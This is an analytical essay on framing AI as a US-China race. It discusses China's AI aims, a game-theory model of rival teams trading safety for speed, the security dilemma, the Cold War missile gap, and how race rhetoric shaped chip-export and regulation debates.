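Beijing's plans are mostly about using AI widely. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology for improving many industries and services, and are not aiming for AGI. In 2025, China's cabinet set a target for AI devices and software agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 percent by 2027, but set no comparable target for having the world's best model.

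Beijing told its companies to avoid Nvidia's H200 chip, which also fits this view. A government desperate to build the most capable model as soon as possible would probably have taken the chips. However, Beijing may have been preparing for a longer contest in which it needs its own chip industry.

There is also evidence that China wants to lead. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Anthropic says Beijing is highly motivated to become the leading AI power and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. China's armed forces already buy commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating groups of unmanned vehicles.

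Chinese companies are more openly interested in the frontier than their government is. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is AGI. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and thought catching up in three to five years was realistic. Both men regard overtaking the Americans as worth trying.

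China's emphasis on wide use may come partly from necessity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress both to Beijing's policy and to constraints on the industry. With more chips, they might compete harder at the frontier.

There is good evidence that China wants to be a leading AI power and to use AI throughout its economy, but the evidence that the state is running a crash programme to reach AGI before America is weak. A secret programme could exist, but it would need a great many of the chips China is short of. Beijing could also change its aims, especially if it came to believe America was about to gain a permanent advantage.

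### How teams trade safety for speed

A race can be dangerous even if every competitor wants to avoid an accident. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why with a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

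Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same level of safety, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

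s = µ ÷ (e × n).

If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. They take more risks when there are more teams, when they dislike each other more, and when capability matters less relative to cutting corners (a small µ).

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. The second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. The leader can make this not worth doing by lowering its own safety to

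s = Δ ÷ e,

or to 1 if Δ is larger than e. A leader with a small lead therefore takes large risks. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the chance of a disaster is 70 percent.

With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
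| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting corners is likely to decide the result. A team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' capability has to choose one level of safety for every situation, including those where it would have won comfortably. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

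AI companies today are closest to the last column, since benchmarks show roughly where everyone's released models stand. That is no reason to stop publishing results, because countries can't check an agreement to slow down if they hide everything from each other. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model supports part of the case for keeping a large lead, because a larger lead (Δ) lets the leader be more careful. Anthropic similarly argues that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. But safety in the model depends on the lead divided by the enmity. If a policy doubles both America's lead and the enmity between the two countries, the leader is no safer than before.

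Mistakes about the lead also matter, because a leader that underestimates its lead takes unnecessary risk. If e is 1 and the real lead is 0.8, the leader can keep the risk of disaster to 20 percent. If it believed its lead was only 0.4, it would accept a risk of 60 percent.

These figures are illustrative. The model has one race and one winner, and cutting safety always makes a team faster. Real companies release model after model, rivals copy them, and some safety work also makes a product more useful. The model also leaves out governments, which could require every team in their country to take the same precautions. That would remove much of the reason for those companies to cut safety to get ahead of one another.

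### When defence looks like a threat

Race framing can also make two countries more hostile even when neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. One country acts to protect itself, another can't be sure the action is only defensive and responds with its own, and both end up less secure. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones.

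AI for hacking fits both of Jervis's conditions fairly well. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first, but a Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote of the model that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun."

American officials describe chip controls as a way to keep advanced computing from China's armed forces. But the controls also hold back Chinese hospitals and online shops, so to Beijing they look like an attempt to stop the country from developing. Beijing then spends more on its own chips, which Washington can take as proof that China is preparing for a long conflict.

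*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* provides some experimental evidence of this effect on the Chinese public. Researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users in China of either the competition with America over AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, then asked how willing they were to share personal data. The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies. The experiment measured what people said in a survey, which may differ from what they do, but it suggests that American pressure can make it easier for Chinese companies to collect data.

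The security dilemma explains a conflict only if both sides mainly want to be safe. If one side wants to dominate, reassurance won't help, and the other is right to prepare. People who disagree about describing AI as a race therefore often disagree about China's aims too.

### The missile gap

Governments can be badly mistaken about who is ahead. In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" in his 1960 campaign for president.

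The missile gap was in America's favor. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and analysts had worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed they would build about that many. After satellites photographed much more of the country, a September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the true number was probably lower still. The United States had several times as many missiles.

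The mistaken belief in a missile gap affected American policy, though it is hard to say how much. Eisenhower's government sped up its missile programmes after Sputnik, and Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles and submarines in March 1961. By then his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that there was no gap, so fear of one can't explain the whole build-up. The air force also wanted far more missiles than the thousand Minutemen McNamara eventually approved. But McNamara said in 1967 that America would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. The Soviets built up their forces in turn, and by about 1970 they had more land-based long-range missiles than the Americans.

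Many Americans now have a similarly mistaken view of AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 36 percent said China was more advanced at developing AI and only 12 percent said America was. Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and a third weren't sure. People who used chatbots were as likely as others to put China ahead.

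Officials have better information about AI than Eisenhower's analysts had about missiles, because anyone can test a released model. A mistake as large as the missile gap is more likely over things that outsiders can't test, such as unreleased models, smuggled chips or Beijing's intentions. Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks people also confuse China's resources with its capabilities, much as the missile analysts did. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Qian also notes that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although scientists who return to China get a lot of attention.

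Estimates of a rival's progress can also be too low. In 1949, just after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, American intelligence still thought the country would most probably have one in 1953. The missile gap is therefore a good reason to check claims about a rival's progress, but not to assume that they are always exaggerated.

### One race, opposite policies

In July 2025, the White House published its AI plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan begins by stating that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). The White House used this goal to support quite different measures. It wanted to remove rules that hold AI companies back and to favour states with fewer AI rules when handing out federal money. It also wanted stricter enforcement of chip controls, and research on how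 to understand and control AI systems, which shows that a government can try to win the race without ignoring safety.

Sacks has used estimates of the American lead mainly to argue against regulation. Just after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he put the lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He repeated that figure in June and warned that too much regulation could damage innovation, as Alper reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025). A year later he put the lead at six to nine months. He also said America could lose the race if it set up an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

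The lead that Sacks described had grown by about three months, but his advice had stayed the same. That is consistent if he thinks nine months is also too short a lead to risk, but it means his argument depended little on the estimates. Trump said in January 2026 that America was ahead by a lot, though experts told PolitiFact that China was only months behind. Trump also opposes heavy regulation, so neither a wide lead nor a narrow one has led to a call for more of it.

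People also used R1 to support opposite policies. Amodei thought it made chip controls more important. Transformer reports that it prompted new calls for deregulation, and some experts took it as proof that the controls were making China more self-sufficient. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety the day R1 was released, but he had promised to do so during his campaign, so R1 is unlikely to have been the cause.

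Much the same happened when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation, as Constantin reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026). The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questioned why American companies were spending so much more than Chinese ones. Bessent threatened sanctions, while Thorbecke concluded in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that America needed better open models. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* thought K3 showed the limits of chip controls.

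K3 was a weak reason for changing any of these policies, because its score fit the existing trend for Chinese models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. Mowshowitz complained that people respond to every strong Chinese model by calling for fewer rules in America, and sometimes for selling China more chips. He found the call for chip sales especially strange, since more chips would help China build even better models.

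Marcus made a simpler objection in *An open letter to David Sacks*. He accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that American regulation was the reason. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so there was little regulation to blame. If Sacks replied that he was warning about future rules, China's progress without them would be little evidence of how much harm they would do.

Both sides of the argument over selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China used the race framing. The Trump administration said the sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from trying to catch up. Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on Asia in his first term, called that idea a "fantasy" and said the sales would damage America's chances of winning, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump's green light for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire* (2026). Both sides agreed that America had to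 win, so the race framing could not settle their disagreement about how chip sales affect Chinese industry.

### Whether the words change decisions

Politicians and companies clearly talk about a race, but it is much harder to show that they would have decided differently without the idea. The best evidence of influence concerns Biden's chip controls. Transformer reports that Biden officials told Axios they had designed every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. These officials took part in the decisions, and the policy followed from the belief. Their account doesn't show that the word "race" persuaded them, since they had also seen evidence about China's armed forces and about what large models could do.

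Transformer's article traces how American companies have used the idea of an AI race since China published its 2017 AI plan. It draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, warned of China while asking for more military spending on AI. A researcher at the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

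Companies benefited from the argument that AI is a race, but the history doesn't show that the argument caused the increase in Pentagon spending. Between 2021 and 2024, Russia invaded Ukraine and ChatGPT came out, and either could have led the Pentagon to spend more. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found the same argument in debates over competition law, data privacy and government support for industry. This shows that the argument is widely used, but not how often it works.

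Describing AI as a race sometimes fails to persuade legislators. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters had warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump, who already agreed with the race argument, signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, again citing a race with America's adversaries.

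Supporters of tighter chip controls warned for two years that American chips were reaching China, and the White House loosened the rules anyway, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The article credits the change of mood in late 2026 to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive admitted under oath on 1 December that some of its chips had ended up in China. If that is right, a concrete case built support for tighter controls after years of talking about the race had failed to.

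GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report from January 2019, describes a more direct test of the race language. Researchers told American participants that experts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some participants one of three short news articles. One article said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a security official. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. Of these, one quoted Elon Musk on the danger, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

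Everyone then said how far they agreed that America should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The article about staying ahead changed little. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the power of race framing than it seems. Even the participants who read no article had been told about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't measure what happens when people never hear of one. The Hawking article warned of the same war as the Musk article but had no clear effect, which suggests that small differences in wording or speaker matter. Reading one short article is also very different from hearing years of speeches, and public attitudes toward China and AI have changed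 a great deal since.

Recent polls suggest that voters want the United States to lead in AI and also want strict rules. In RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. People who knew more about AI thought leadership was more important, but were no more worried about China leading. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

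People in other countries share Americans' preference for safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China. Participants judged invented policies whose features varied at random, which let researchers measure how much each feature mattered. On average, people in every country preferred safety to innovation, and people overall preferred international rules to national ones. If race framing makes strict rules hard to pass, it probably does so by influencing politicians and companies more than voters.

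### Keeping a lead or leaving the race

Anthropic's *2028* makes the most detailed case for staying ahead. Besides its point about who will shape the rules, it argues that China's government would use the best AI for repression, and that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that this lead would help with safety, because companies would have more time and Beijing would have more reason to negotiate. The argument about time is consistent with Armstrong's model. The argument about negotiation is less certain, since a country that is falling behind may refuse any agreement that would keep it behind.

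*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) takes the opposite side. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, rules slow companies down a great deal, and getting ahead without them makes a country more secure. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

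He is most convincing about how rules affect companies, because some of the rules they oppose would barely slow them. His evidence is partly indirect, since much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. He is less convincing about whether a lead can last. He cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in 13 months, but a percentage gap is a poor measure of how far ahead in time a country is. A leader can also stay half a year ahead for years, even though rivals soon match each of its models.

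Fast diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's proposal. If dangerous capabilities reach other countries within months, American rules can't keep those capabilities from people who use foreign models. The rules can still prevent accidents at American companies and give defenders time, but protection against foreign models requires agreements with other countries or better defences at home.

Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to the race story itself. His 2025 paper calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction", and Transformer's article says that the story may rest on basic misunderstandings of China's priorities, and that it distorts debate in both countries and makes cooperation harder. The danger is that each government will come to believe the other is racing towards AGI and start racing itself. The evidence supports him on China's current aims, but it is a weaker guide to the future because Beijing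 could decide to race for its own reasons.

Others reply that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion described China as the only power with the military, economic, diplomatic and technological strength to displace the United States as the world's most influential country. Both Trump's first administration and Biden's treated China as America's main competitor. Ignoring the rivalry would also be a policy choice with consequences. If America sold China unlimited chips and stopped guarding its own models' weights, Chinese developers would probably advance faster, and China's armed forces would benefit.

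That is good reason to think the competition is real, but it doesn't follow that America must build AI as fast as it can. A government can guard its chips and weights against a rival, require safety tests at home and negotiate with that rival over shared dangers. Even Sacks thought America and China could find some common ground on AI, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

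In her December 2026 essay, Qian accepts that America should care about its lead, and asks when that lead would be large enough to allow regulation. She argues that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. When benchmarks show China behind, people worry about its electricity, engineers, data or factories instead, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation. Some of these worries are reasonable, since a country can gain a great deal from wide adoption without having the best model. But a slowdown at the frontier would not change most of the things people are worried about.

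Amodei gives part of an answer when he says that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead. Under that rule, a lead of seven months would already allow a slowdown of several months. The rule doesn't set how much of the lead to keep in reserve in case the estimate is wrong or the rival speeds up. Anthropic sets a target lead of 12 to 24 months but doesn't say that America should slow down once it reaches that target. A government could answer Qian by stating in advance what lead it needs, how it will measure that lead and what it will do with the time.
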